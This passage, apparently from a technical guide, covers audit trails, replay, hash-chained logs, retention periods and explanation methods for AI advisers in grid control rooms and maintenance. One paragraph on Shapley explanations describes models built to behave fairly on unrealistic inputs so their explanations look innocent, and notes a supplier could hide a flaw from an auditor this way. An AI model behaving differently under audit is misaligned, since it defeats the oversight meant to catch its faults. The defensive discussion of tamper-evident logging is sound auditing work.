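| Times (UTC) | Readings taken 13:31:58 to 13:32:02; calculation finished 13:32:06; advice on screen 13:32:07; clock error under 2 milliseconds |
| Inputs | 50,000 readings: 49,612 good, 371 out of date, 17 filled in by the state estimator; full copy attached |
| Versions | Model 4.2.1; data preparation 2.8; network model of 5 October; autumn line limits; random seed 8841 |
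| Output | Option 1: open line A, C falls from 300 to 250 MW (90% range 243 to 257). Option 2: use the battery, C falls to 252 MW (245 to 259) |
| Explanation as shown | "C is at 111%. Opening A brings it to 93% but leaves the system exposed to the loss of B. The battery also brings it to 93%, without that exposure, for about £10,000." |
| Checks | Simulation confirms both loadings. Option 1 adds one unsafe outage (loss of B puts D at 125%); option 2 adds none |
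| Screen | Image attached; both options visible without scrolling; last time to decide 13:45 |
| Decision | 13:38:20, shift operator 14, authorised to decide alone, refused option 1 and chose option 2. Reason: thunderstorm near line B |
| Outcome | 13:44, C at 254 MW; no line failed in the next two hours |
| Chain | Previous hash 91af…; this record's hash e03b… |

Both options bring C to 93%, so a log of the loadings alone would make the operator's choice look like a waste of £10,000. The outage check and the stated reason explain the choice. The table shows the full record together, but the software should write the decision and the outcome as separate entries that cite the run number. If it filled in blanks in an earlier entry instead, nobody could distinguish a normal update from tampering.

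General-purpose templates cover only part of what is needed to reconstruct a recommendation. The prototype log in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives every event a number, a timestamp and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, and leaves the rest to a free-form field. An engineer can't reliably search free text for every recommendation based on out-of-date readings, for example, so a control room should give the quality flags and the decision their own fields. The international logging standard ISO/IEC 24970, which includes an information model for logged events, may eventually settle some of the format. By June 2026 it was in the final steps before publication.

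### Replay, and what defeats it

Replay means running the recorded model version on the recorded inputs to see whether it gives the recorded output. This is a good test of the whole record, because a missing setting or wrong version will often change the output. It doesn't test whether the recommendation was good, since a bad model can also reproduce its output.

A replay's numbers can differ slightly from the originals because computers round each result, and hardware that adds many numbers in parallel may add them in a different order each time. Engineers therefore allow a tolerance, but they also need to compare the ranking. Options 1 and 2 leave C at 92.6% and 93.3% of its limit, so a replay could match both figures to within one percentage point and still put the battery first, which is a different recommendation.

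Unrecorded preprocessing is probably the easiest obstacle to miss. Suppose the company stores raw meter readings, but code between the meter and the model fills gaps with the last good value. Line C's meter drops out, the code substitutes 240 MW from an hour earlier, and the adviser reports no overload. An engineer who later replays the raw readings through a newer version of the code, which rejects old values, will get a warning that never appeared at the time. The company can avoid this by saving a copy of the data as it enters the model, along with the raw value wherever the two differ.

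The historian is no substitute for that copy. Many historians save space by storing a reading only when it has changed by some minimum amount, and they interpolate the rest. Readings delayed by a communications fault can also overwrite earlier estimates when they arrive. A query in March for the readings of 6 October may return better data than the adviser had, which would make the adviser's mistakes look inexplicable. Eventually the historian may overwrite the data altogether.

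Replay can fail if a supplier updates a hosted model without changing its version number. The company can catch many such updates by submitting the same cases every morning, including lines A to D, and comparing the answers with the previous day's.

Randomness makes a recommendation harder to reproduce. Some optimisers search at random and repeat an answer only if they start from the same seed, a number that fixes the random sequence. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that engineers usually build randomness into language models too. If the supplier doesn't reveal the seed, an engineer can run the case 100 times and count how often the recorded advice appears. Thirty appearances would make the record plausible but wouldn't prove it. If the advice never appears, the record is suspect, although an answer the system gives 3% of the time would still be absent from about 5% of such 100-run tests ($0.97^{100}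 \approx 0.05$).

### What the supplier's contract must secure

A company can replay a recommendation only if someone has kept the model that produced it. The contract should oblige the supplier to preserve every version that gave advice, in a form that still runs, for as long as the company keeps its logs. Depositing copies with a third party protects the company if the supplier goes out of business. If the supplier won't release the model, the company can settle for the right to watch the supplier run a replay within a few days of a request. This is worse because the supplier is checking its own work.

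The contract also needs to require the supplier to give notice before each update, assign a new version number after every retraining, and provide access to random seeds. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend writing audit capabilities into cloud contracts and asking where the supplier hosts its models. The AI Act's retention duties cover only logs under a company's control, so it is safest for the grid company to receive its own copy of each log entry as the software writes it, in a format it can read without the supplier's programs.

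The supplier's contract should allow the grid company to give investigators complete records without the supplier's permission. A confidentiality clause that treats the adviser's outputs as the supplier's trade secrets could prevent the company from answering a formal request for data. Klaus Kaschnitz, who co-led the Iberian panel, said that third parties had not consented to sending their data, according to Lusa's *Portugal* (2025). Gathering the data took about 150 formal requests over five months.

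### Showing that nobody has altered the record

The lawyers in the NESO inquiry had to find out whether anyone had improperly changed control-room records. A hash chain can answer part of that question by computer. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, and changing even one character of the file gives a completely different code. In a chain, each code also depends on the one before:

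$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is entry $i$, $H$ is the hash function and $h_i$ is the resulting code. Recent AI log designs such as *Mandato* (2026) use this construction, but tamper-evident logging is older than today's AI systems.

Suppose someone deletes the warning about the loss of B from an old entry. The entry no longer matches its stored hash. If they replace that hash too, the next entry no longer matches the new one. A verification program checks the log from the beginning and reports the first mismatch. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) tampered with logs in 2,000 randomised trials, and verification detected every change. Nakrani acknowledges that this follows from the mathematics, so the trials mainly show that the software works as intended. The more useful finding is that the protection added only tens of microseconds per event, so speed is no reason to do without it.

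A hash chain does not show that an entry was true when written. If the software records that both options were visible even though one was hidden, or an operator gives a false reason, the chain will preserve the false entry.

A hash chain alone also doesn't stop someone who controls the whole log, because that person can change an entry and recompute all the later hashes. Removing the newest entries is even easier, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a privacy filter for AI assistants that can see a user's screen, acknowledges that its check accepts a log with the end cut off, and even an empty one.

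The remedy is to store the latest hash with someone outside the company's control, such as the regulator or a timestamping service. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, uses such an outside copy to expose a rewrite of the entire log. But if the company does this hourly, someone can still remove up to an hour of new entries, which are the ones that matter after an accident. The software should also send out a hash whenever an alarm sounds or an operator accepts or refuses advice.

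If the software never writes an entry, the chain shows no break, but counting the entries can reveal the omission. An adviser that runs every five minutes should log 288 runs a day, so a day with 287 needs an explanation. One likely cause is a crash after the advice appears but before the record reaches the disk. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) studies how to make each decision record durable and the tradeoffs involved. A control room could withhold advice until its record is saved, but then a full disk would block advice during an emergency. It seems better, when the disk is full, to display the advice, write the record to a second machine and raise an alarm.

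Routine deletion also needs planning, since removing old entries breaks the chain. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lets companies either keep the integrity proofs for deleted records or accept a date before which nobody can verify the log. The aiAuthZ design makes the contents of old entries unreadable but keeps their hashes, so the remaining chain can still be verified.

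### How much to store

The copy of the inputs takes up nearly all the space. If each reading needs 40 bytes for its identifier, time, value and quality flag, 50,000 readings come to 2 MB. One recommendation every five minutes makes 105,120 a year:

$$105{,}120 \times 2\ \text{MB} \approx 210\ \text{GB}$$

Five years of records take up about 1 terabyte (TB) and fit on an ordinary disk. For comparison, the Iberian panel's factual report drew on more than 300 GB of data, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. Old model versions can take up nearly as much room as the inputs. A model with a 500 MB weights file that retrains every night adds about 183 GB a year. Even so, the cost of storage doesn't justify keeping only a sample of a switching adviser's records.

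Saving the same 50,000 readings every four seconds, whether or not the adviser ran, would take nearly 16 TB a year. Maintenance tools can need far more storage. A vibration sensor that takes 20,000 measurements a second at 4 bytes each produces 2.5 TB a year, so a plant with 1,000 of them would have to store 2,500 TB a year. The company can instead keep all the measurements around each alert and a random sample from quiet periods, so engineers can look for failures the tool missed.

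Sampling records is good for estimating how often a tool is wrong but nearly useless for investigating one event. If the company keeps records from 1% of quiet periods, there is a 99% chance it has discarded the one an investigator wants. A reasonable compromise is to keep everything for several months and then discard some of the records from quiet periods only. Records of alerts, refused recommendations and anything close to an incident should stay complete.

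Keeping this much data also creates a security risk. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that attackers can use centralised operational data to plan attacks with more targeted physical effects. A year of complete grid states would show them which outages do the most damage. The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the OT network without giving outside systems a way in. The archive should follow that pattern, be encrypted, and log everyone who reads it.

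### How long to keep it

The AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, but the European Commission's *Article 26* also calls for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. How long a real investigation took gives some idea of what is appropriate for a grid.

| Event | Days after the Iberian blackout |
|---|---|
| A ten-day recording buffer runs out | 10 |
| ENTSO-E sets up the expert panel (12 May 2025) | 14 |
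| The panel publishes its factual report (3 October 2025) | 158 |
| The six-month minimum ends | 183 |
| The panel publishes its final report (20 March 2026) | 326 |

A company that deleted its logs after six months would have had them for the factual report but not for the last 143 days, when the panel was analysing the root causes. EPRI notes that detailed analysis often requires further information, such as records of earlier, milder disturbances. The final report also left liability to national authorities, whose work can take longer. Six months is therefore too short for a switching adviser, and even one year leaves little room to examine earlier records. The five years in the company's own list of requirements is a judgement, but it is defensible because storage costs little.

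The ten-day buffer in the table comes from North America, where the standard for disturbance recorders means keeping ten days of continuous recordings, according to Gehringer, who works for an equipment supplier. The standard doesn't apply in Spain, but a Spanish recorder with the same buffer would have overwritten its blackout data four days before the panel existed, unless someone had copied it first. An AI audit trail should therefore suspend deletion automatically after any blackout, unexpected disconnection or disputed decision, without waiting for an investigator to ask.

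Longer retention would have solved only some of the panel's problems, because a retention rule can't supply data that nobody recorded or that its owner won't share. "Some data simply doesn't exist," Kaschnitz said, referring mainly to small units such as household solar panels. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) reports that the grid companies in Portugal and France delivered their data on time, while data from third parties in Spain was harder to obtain. In a presentation on the investigation, Gouverneur attributes delays to difficulty getting high-quality data from several Spanish distribution and generation companies.

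### Records from the time, or explanations made for the auditor

Companies disagree about whether they must record the reasons for a recommendation when the AI makes it or can work them out later if an auditor asks. Swidey, in an opinion article for Utility Dive, argues for recording them at the time. He gives the example of an AI tool that reduces 10,000 security events a day to 500 alerts, and asks whether the utility could account for the 9,500 events the tool dismissed. By the time an auditor asks, he argues, the company may have retrained the model three times and lost the weights behind the decision. He regards most "explainability" features as rationalisations after the fact, and wants a trace of the actual computation for each decision. Swidey founded a company that sells AI decision-making frameworks to regulated businesses, so he profits if utilities agree, but his point about lost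 weights is sound.

A company can reconstruct an explanation later if it still has the exact model and inputs, because it can replay the recommendation. An explanation computed this way next year can be as faithful as one computed on the day. It may even be better, because an engineer with a week can use slower and more thorough methods than software with two seconds. Most explanation methods only approximate what the model computed, so an explanation recorded at the time can also be inaccurate. The full computational trace of a neural network consists of millions of multiplications, which no auditor could read.

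Both sides are partly right. An investigator can use a later explanation to find out why the model ranked option 1 first, as long as the replay succeeds, but needs a record from the time to find out what the operator knew at 14:32. A new explanation that gives great weight to the loss of B would mislead an inquiry if the screen had never mentioned it. The company should therefore store the original explanation and label every later one with its date, its method and the result of the replay.

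An operator's reasons are harder to reconstruct than a model's because the operator's decision can't be rerun. EPRI also warns that hindsight can make a sequence of events look predictable and lead to unfair blame. An operator with 15 minutes to decide doesn't have time to write a long explanation, but can pick "weather" from a short list or say the reason aloud on a recorded line. Any details the operator adds at the end of the shift should go in as a new entry with its own timestamp.

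### Testing the trail by rebuilding old recommendations

Before relying on the audit trail, the company should pick past recommendations at random and try to rebuild them. Someone who wasn't on shift should do this without the supplier's help, because both the operators and the supplier can fill gaps from memory. A rebuild succeeds if that person can verify the entry against a lodged hash, replay the model and get the same ranking, with numbers within the tolerance, reproduce the screen, and say who made the decision and why. A limit of one working day per case is reasonable, since a log that takes a month to decipher won't help much after a blackout.

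The sample must be taken from a source outside the log, because a sample drawn from the log would leave out any missing entries. It could come from the adviser's run schedule or the grid's record of switching actions. The sample should also include difficult cases, such as the oldest records, the days around a model update and a night with communication faults.

If a fraction $p$ of all records is defective, the chance that $n$ random records all pass is $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 5\%$ and $n = 59$, that chance is just under 5%, so if 59 random records all pass, the company can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of all records are defective. Testing only 10 would be much weaker evidence, because all 10 would pass about 6% of the time even if a quarter of all records were defective. The difficult cases don't count towards the 59 because they weren't picked at random, but the first failures will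 probably turn up among them.

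## Explaining a model's output to an engineer

An engineer who has successfully replayed a recommendation still doesn't know why the model produced it. Suppose a maintenance tool estimates a 45% risk that a pump will fail this month. The engineer who has to approve the repair may ask which readings raised the risk, what reading would have prevented the alert, whether other pumps have behaved like this, or what will happen if the pump keeps running. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles, lists such requests as why, why-not, what-if and how-to questions. These questions need different kinds of explanation, and an engineer can answer some of them without looking inside the model.

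### Explaining the model and justifying the action

When the switching adviser recommends opening line A, an engineer can ask why the adviser chose that action or whether the action is a good one. An explanation of the model answers the first question, for example by showing that line C's loading contributed most to the option's score. A justification of the action answers the second, for example by showing that opening A brings C back within its limit but that D would overload if B then failed. The justification depends on the physics of the grid, so it would hold even if the adviser had picked line A at random.

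An engineer approving a single action often needs only the justification for it. Explaining the model is necessary when the engineer is responsible for the tool itself. They may need to know why it keeps recommending switching over batteries, whether it accounts for outages, or how it will behave once a new solar farm connects.

To justify an action, the engineer needs a way to predict its consequences without relying on the model. Grid companies have simulators for this, but simulators of other equipment can be less trustworthy. In *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation*, Zech, Hammes and colleagues (2026) describe learned controllers for heating and lighting that looked promising in simulation, but the gap between simulation and a real university building was larger than the team had expected. The pump may have no simulator. Nobody can calculate whether its bearing will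 last another three weeks, so the engineer has to justify the repair from the readings, the history of similar pumps and perhaps an inspection.

### The main ways to explain a model

The simplest approach is to use a model that an engineer can read. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether the bearing is above 80 °C and then whether vibration is above 7 millimetres per second, and each path through the questions ends in a recommendation. An engineer can follow the path and object to a threshold that makes no sense for this type of pump. Fidelity, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed, is perfect because the explanation is the model. Ofgem distinguishes sharply between AI, which it thinks nobody can fully test or explain, and other software. A small tree falls in between, since a program learned it from data but an engineer can read every rule.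 However, a readable model may be less accurate, and a tree with thousands of branches is no easier to follow than a neural network.

Feature attribution is useful for models that are too complicated to interpret directly. It assigns each input a share of the output, so an alert based on 60 readings can show the three that mattered most, and the engineer knows where to look first. Many attribution methods work with almost any model. SHAP is one of the best known. *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis* (Chowdhury and Li, 2026) lists uses of SHAP in assessing grid stability, controlling solar installations and diagnosing risks to transmission lines.

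A counterfactual explanation gives a small change in the inputs that would have led to different advice. If the power station had been producing 450 MW instead of 500, the adviser would have had no reason to act on line C, because the northern route carries 60% of the power and C's limit is 270 MW. This tells the engineer how much generation to cut. Counterfactuals also show when the advice was a close call. If a change of 2 MW would have reversed the advice and the meter is only accurate to within 5 MW, the advice may result from measurement error. But a program that searches for the smallest change may propose something impossible, such as lowering the flow on C by 35 MW and leaving D alone while the city still draws 500 MW. Engineers need to restrict the search to states that the equipment can reach.

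Some attribution methods work in much the same way. *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025) describes fault detection with an autoencoder trained on normal readings. When the autoencoder rebuilds a set of readings $x$ badly, a method called ARCANA looks for corrected readings $x'$ that minimise

$$(1-\alpha)\,\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert x' - \mathrm{AE}(x')\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\lVert x' - x\rVert_1$$

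Here $\mathrm{AE}(x')$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the corrected readings. The left-hand term is small when those readings look normal, and the right-hand term keeps the corrections small and few. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.8. The three readings that needed the largest corrections are the candidate causes, and operators see each one plotted beside the values the autoencoder produced.

Software can also look for similar past cases, which suits engineers who reason from precedent. *Driving Operational Excellence in Upstream Oil & Gas* (Kowalchuk, Tewari and colleagues, 2025), a blog post by employees of the software company C3 AI, describes such a system for drilling. The system converts each stretch of sensor data into a list of numbers and finds the past periods whose numbers are most similar. The more often a diagnosis appears among the closest matches, the more probable the system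 rates it. If a drill string vibrates abnormally, for example, the engineer might see earlier periods in which experts diagnosed bit balling, a build-up of sticky rock cuttings on the drill bit. A language model then writes a summary.

The company doesn't report how often the diagnoses are right and calls the applications "potential", so these remain a vendor's claims. A buyer could test them by hiding the diagnoses of 100 old events, counting how many the system recovers, and comparing that with the number it would get right by always guessing the most common fault. Even a correct match doesn't explain why the detector raised the alarm, because a separate search picked the past cases. Those cases are evidence about the machine, and there are fewest of them for rare failures.

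### How Shapley values divide the credit

SHAP builds on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its players. Here the players are the sensors, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this pump and its average output. The method adds the sensors one at a time, notes how much each one raises the output, and averages over every order in which it could have added them. The credit for sensor $i$ is

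$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ sensors and $v(S)$ is the model's output when it knows only the readings in $S$. The square bracket is what sensor $i$ adds to the sensors already there. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those sensors come before $i$.

Suppose the model gives the pump a failure risk of 5% with no readings, 20% with temperature alone, 10% with vibration alone and 45% with both. There are only two orders to average:

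| Order | Temperature adds | Vibration adds |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature first | 20 − 5 = 15 points | 45 − 20 = 25 points |
| Vibration first | 45 − 10 = 35 points | 10 − 5 = 5 points |
| Average | 25 points | 15 points |

The credits add up to 40 percentage points, the difference between 5% and 45%. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020), this is the only way to divide the total that meets three conditions: sensors that add the same amount in every combination get equal credit, a sensor that never adds anything gets none, and if the output is the sum of two parts, each sensor's credit is the sum of its credits for those parts.

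These conditions are reasonable, but credits that meet them can still leave out the most important fact about this pump, which is that heat and vibration together are much more alarming than either alone. Heat alone adds 15 points and vibration alone adds 5. The other 20 points appear only when both are present, and the formula splits them equally. An engineer who sees only "temperature 25, vibration 15" can't distinguish this pump from one where temperature adds 25 points and vibration adds 15 regardless of the other reading.

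### How attributions mislead

Suppose, ignoring vibration, that the pump has two identical temperature probes. Either probe alone gives a risk of 20%, and so do both together. Whichever probe the method adds first gets 15 points and the other gets nothing, so each averages 7.5. A single probe on the same pump would have received all 15. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) uses an example with the same structure to prove that Shapley values can't detect redundancy. The company could remove either probe without losing any information, but nobody could tell that from the 7.5 points. The problem also affects inputs that aren't exact copies. *MinShap* (2026) shows that any input can receive credit even if it adds nothing once the model has all the others.

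With vibration back in the calculation, the extra probe changes the ranking:

| Sensor | Credit with one probe | Credit with two probes | Fall in risk if only this sensor is missing (two probes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature probe 1 | 25 | 10.8 | 0 |
| Temperature probe 2 | – | 10.8 | 0 |
| Vibration | 15 | 18.3 | 25 |

Vibration is now the top reading, so a busy engineer may start with it. The combined credit for temperature has also fallen, from 25 points to about 21.7. Kumar and colleagues derive this effect for any model with a duplicate input. The easiest remedy is to group duplicate sensors before the calculation and treat them as one input.

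The last column shows how two methods can give different results for the same alert. A simpler method than SHAP removes one sensor at a time and records how far the output falls. By that measure, neither temperature probe matters, because the other one still supplies the reading. SHAP instead divides the whole rise in risk among the sensors. Both calculations are correct, but if a screen labels the result only "importance", the engineer can't tell which method produced it.

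Sensors that tend to move together cause a different problem. Most models can't run with a reading missing, so to find the output "with temperature alone", the software fills in vibration values from other pumps. If hot pumps nearly always vibrate, this creates examples of hot pumps that run smoothly, which were absent from the model's training data, and its outputs for them may be arbitrary. The software could instead fill in only vibration values that usually occur at that temperature, but then a sensor the model ignores can get credit because it is correlated with one the model uses. Kumar and colleagues call this choice a catch-22. They also cite experiments by Slack and others, who built discriminatory models that behaved fairly on unrealistic inputs, which made their SHAP explanations look innocent. A supplier could hide a flaw from an auditor in the same way.

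The values the software fills in also set the baseline for every credit. Suppose each extra degree adds 2 points of risk and the pump is at 80 °C. Temperature gets 20 points if the baseline is the fleet average of 70 °C, but only 2 if it is this pump's own average of 79 °C. Both figures are correct, but an engineer who wants to know what has changed needs the pump's own history as the baseline. The screen should show which baseline the software used.

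Exact Shapley values also take too long to compute for large models. Twenty sensors have more than a million combinations, so programs sample them or take other shortcuts, and two runs on the same alert can credit the sensors differently. LIME, another popular method, fits a simple formula to the model's outputs for inputs close to the actual ones. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME by removing the inputs that each ranks highest. When each method's top three inputs to one neural network were removed, SHAP scored 0.84 and LIME 0.98, so the methods can't always have picked the same three.

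An accurate explanation of a wrong output is the hardest failure to notice. If a broken temperature probe reports 95 °C, the high reading really did raise the model's output, and "high bearing temperature" is a plausible reason to replace the bearing. The explanation is faithful, but the team carries out a needless repair. Plausibility is therefore a poor test of whether an output is right. *Multistep and Multivariate Time Series Explainability with GradientSHAP* (2026) explains wind power forecasts and finds that the attributions largely match how wind power behaves. That is reassuring about the model in general, but it doesn't show that a particular forecast is right, because a forecast that is far too high could also depend mainly on wind speed.

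### Tests an engineer can run

An engineer can test an attribution by removing inputs and watching how the output changes. *Shapley in Context* (2026), a study of financial text, separately removes the most important inputs, which should change the output a lot, and the least important, which should hardly change it. For the pump, removing the temperature reading lowers the predicted risk from 45% to 10%, while removing vibration lowers it only to 20%, which agrees with the ranking. Engineers should remove readings from duplicate probes together. They should replace removed readings with values from a machine running normally rather than with zero, because a vibration reading of zero may mean that the pump has stopped.

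The test also needs a comparison with randomly chosen inputs. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, one model's score stayed at 0.62 whether the test removed the top 3 inputs or the top 82. That could mean that only the top three affect the output, or that the output shifts by about the same amount whenever any input is missing. Removing three inputs at random would help distinguish these explanations, because the output should hardly change if only the top three affect it.

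Suppliers may also mean different things by "fidelity". *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which covers energy systems, calculates it from how closely the baseline plus the credits adds up to the model's output:

$$\text{Fidelity} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error of the sum}}{\text{variance of the output}}$$

The pump's credits pass, since 5 + 25 + 15 = 45. But if a programming error swapped the credits for temperature and vibration, the sum would still be 45 and the score would still be perfect. This formula can catch a poor approximation, but it doesn't test whether the right sensor got the credit.

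To test stability, an engineer can change the readings by no more than the sensors' own error and compute the explanation again. The same paper measures stability by comparing the credits $\psi(x)$ with the new credits $\psi(x')$, averaged over many cases:

$$\text{Stability} = 1 - \frac{E\,\lVert \psi(x) - \psi(x') \rVert_2}{E\,\lVert \psi(x) \rVert_2}$$

Suppose the temperature changes by 0.3 °C and the pump's credits go from 25 and 15 to 18 and 22. The credits have moved by $\sqrt{7^2 + 7^2} \approx 9.9$ from an original size of $\sqrt{25^2 + 15^2} \approx 29.2$, so stability here is about 0.66. More importantly, vibration is now the top reading even though the risk is still 45%. Repeating this test 100 times and counting how often the top reading changes gives a number that a maintenance team can understand. If the risk itself varies widely, the fault is in the model, not the explanation.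 In the paper, the fault detection models had stable explanations, but those of a neural network for energy were highly sensitive to small changes.

The baseline needs a similar check. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026) uses a baseline of 500 past cases from different seasons and temperatures, resamples them 20 times and compares the resulting rankings of the inputs using Kendall's $\tau$. This is the share of input pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value near 1 means the choice of past cases hardly affects the ranking.

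The most convincing test of an explanation is to plant a known fault, because the engineer then knows the right answer. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) uses artificial machine data in which every failure has a recorded cause. In one test set, its causal model detected all 62 failures of three types and identified the right cause each time. It detected three of the seven tool-wear failures and identified the right cause for only one. The other three types follow fixed rules about the sensor readings, whereas tool wear is partly random, which is probably closer to how a real bearing wears out.

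A simple way to test an explanation is to add 10 °C to one probe's readings in old data and see whether the explanation identifies that probe. Engineers should also introduce sensor faults, such as a stuck reading, to see whether the explanation would lead the team to suspect the sensor or to replace a healthy bearing.

### Two studies on real equipment

In *Explainable AI Guided Unsupervised Fault Diagnostics for High-Voltage Circuit Breakers*, Hsu, Frusque and colleagues (2025) planted faults in a real circuit breaker in a laboratory by tightening or loosening its spring by 10% and thinning the oil in the damper that cushions its movement. They recorded 340 opening operations with three vibration sensors and a microphone. An autoencoder trained only on healthy operations detected 98% of the faulty ones. Another program then sorted the operations into five groups without labels for the planted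 faults, and the groups matched the true conditions well.

Hsu and colleagues used integrated gradients to explain the groups. This method moves the input in small steps from a baseline, here the average healthy recording, to the actual recording, and adds up how strongly each part affects the output along the way. The result highlights the moments and sound frequencies that put an operation in its group. In tests that blanked out up to 30% of each recording, blanking the highlighted parts changed the output considerably more than blanking random parts, so the highlights reflect what the model uses.

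However, the highlights show why an operation belongs to one group and not another, which isn't quite the same as why the autoencoder flagged it. Someone still has to recognise that an extra burst of vibration around 200 milliseconds suggests a worn damper. Hsu and colleagues intend the highlights for experts but don't report that any expert used them to find a fault. They also tested only one breaker, which was carrying no current.

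Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, studied programs that learn when to charge and discharge the battery in a German campus building. They used three months of measurements and market electricity prices. They decided against SHAP because they consider its attributions unstable for programs that make a sequence of decisions, though they don't report testing this. Instead, they retrained each program without one of its inputs and compared the profits.

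Retraining the most profitable program without the electricity price cut its profit from €568 to €31, which makes sense for a program that buys and sells electricity. But retraining it without the humidity reading cut the profit to about €33, which is hard to believe, and a different program earned more without humidity than with it. Each retraining produces a new program, so some of these differences may come from chance. An engineer who wants to know what the installed program relies on should change that program's inputs without retraining it. Butt and colleagues judged the explanations by their own knowledge of the field and considered evaluation with people outside the scope of their work.

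### Should high-stakes tools use only readable models?

Some researchers would avoid most of these problems by allowing only interpretable models in high-stakes work. The best-known statement of this view is Cynthia Rudin's 2019 article *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*. A separate explanation of a complicated model must be wrong some of the time, because if it always matched the model, the company could use the explanation instead. The engineer usually can't tell when the explanation is wrong. If an interpretable model performs about as well, there is little reason to accept that risk.

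*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026), a study of grid switching, gives this argument some support. Dmitruka and Freivalds trained a neural network to operate a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. They then trained a decision tree to imitate it, using only situations in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit. In 100 test runs, the tree kept the grid going for the full three weeks 59 times, the neural network 37 times and a program that did nothing 3 times. They acknowledge that their network was only partly trained, so the result shows that a readable tree can beat a mediocre network, but a better network might have beaten the tree.

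The tree would be a poor explanation of the network it imitates. The two produced the same action in only 78% of the test situations. The network relied mainly on line loadings, while the tree relied mainly on which busbar each element was connected to. If a company ran the network and displayed the tree as its explanation, engineers would sometimes see a different action from the one the network recommended, and the reasons would be misleading even when the actions matched. Running the tree itself would avoid this problem.

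The tree was readable, but that didn't make it safe. In one run it briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit, and its rules may work badly when the same busbar arrangement carries different loads. Dmitruka and Freivalds conclude that something other than the learned model must enforce the safety limits. An engineer can follow any single path through the tree, but some paths have as many as 18 questions, and they don't report showing the tree to any operators.

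The usual reply to Rudin is that a readable model can be much less accurate, and a wrong recommendation does harm however clear the reasons for it are. In the battery study, a decision tree that imitated the best program earned €29, while the program itself earned €568. The comparison is slightly unfair to trees because this one was limited to five successive tests and three actions (charging, discharging and idling), while the program could set any current up to 60 amperes. Because the tree still did better than the battery's existing controls, Butt and colleagues recommend it, but only for owners who want a simple, transparent system.

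Another reply is that engineers can check a recommendation without understanding how the model reached it. Searching a trillion grid arrangements for a good one is hard, but simulating the one the adviser proposes is easy. An opaque optimiser may well be safer than a readable decision tree if every proposal from the optimiser is tested in a good simulation and the tree's proposals are not. But this works only for outputs that somebody checks. Simulating the opening of line A can't reveal that the adviser overlooked a better option or failed to give advice when it should have.

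A readable model therefore matters most where nobody will check its output. If a company no longer inspects the pumps that a model rates as healthy, reading the model's rules beforehand is one of the few ways to find a bad rule. Accuracy can matter more for switching advice, where a simulation precedes every action. In both cases, it makes sense to build the readable model first and measure, on the company's own data, how much accuracy a more complicated one would add. The grid and battery studies had opposite results, so a company can't assume either will hold for its own equipment.

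## Checking a recommendation before anyone acts on it

A simulation can catch an unsafe switching proposal only if its input data are correct and it finishes before the operator has to decide. Other checks therefore have to come first, and it makes sense to start with the quickest, because simulating a proposal that depends on a dead meter wastes time. The times below are illustrative and assume a switching adviser whose operator has 15 minutes to decide.

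| Check | Time allowed | If the proposal fails |
|---|---|---|
| Are the inputs fresh and plausible? | 1 second | Withhold it if the bad reading could change the advice; otherwise warn |
| Does the case resemble the training data? | 1 second | Warn, and rely on the simulation; withhold if no simulation exists |
| Is the output within physical and operating limits? | 1 second | Withhold |
| Does an independent calculation agree? | 2 minutes | Withhold, or show the added risk if the grid is already overloaded |
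| Does the operator approve? | Until the last time to decide | Go to the fallback |

When the software withholds a proposal, the operator should see that it did so and why, then turn to the fallback. For switching, the fallback is the operators' own search for a remedy, which *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes as mostly manual. If that search takes eight minutes, an operator with 15 minutes must start it within the first seven. A check that hasn't finished by then counts as failed.

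### Fresh and plausible inputs

American grid companies already have to check their data in this way, though not because of AI. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) lists problems that a company's criteria for checking data may cover: readings outside a set range, readings that haven't updated within a set time, measured values that someone has manually replaced, and any other data that looks suspect. Operators must be able to see the quality of the data, for example through colour codes, and an AI adviser can use the same quality flags.

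A range check misses a wrong value that falls within the normal range, such as the hour-old 240 MW that the software filled in when line C's meter failed. But lines A and B both feed C, and their meters show 150 MW each, so C must be carrying about 300 MW. The 60 MW gap shows that at least one of the three values is wrong, though not which one. A state estimator makes this kind of comparison across the whole grid.

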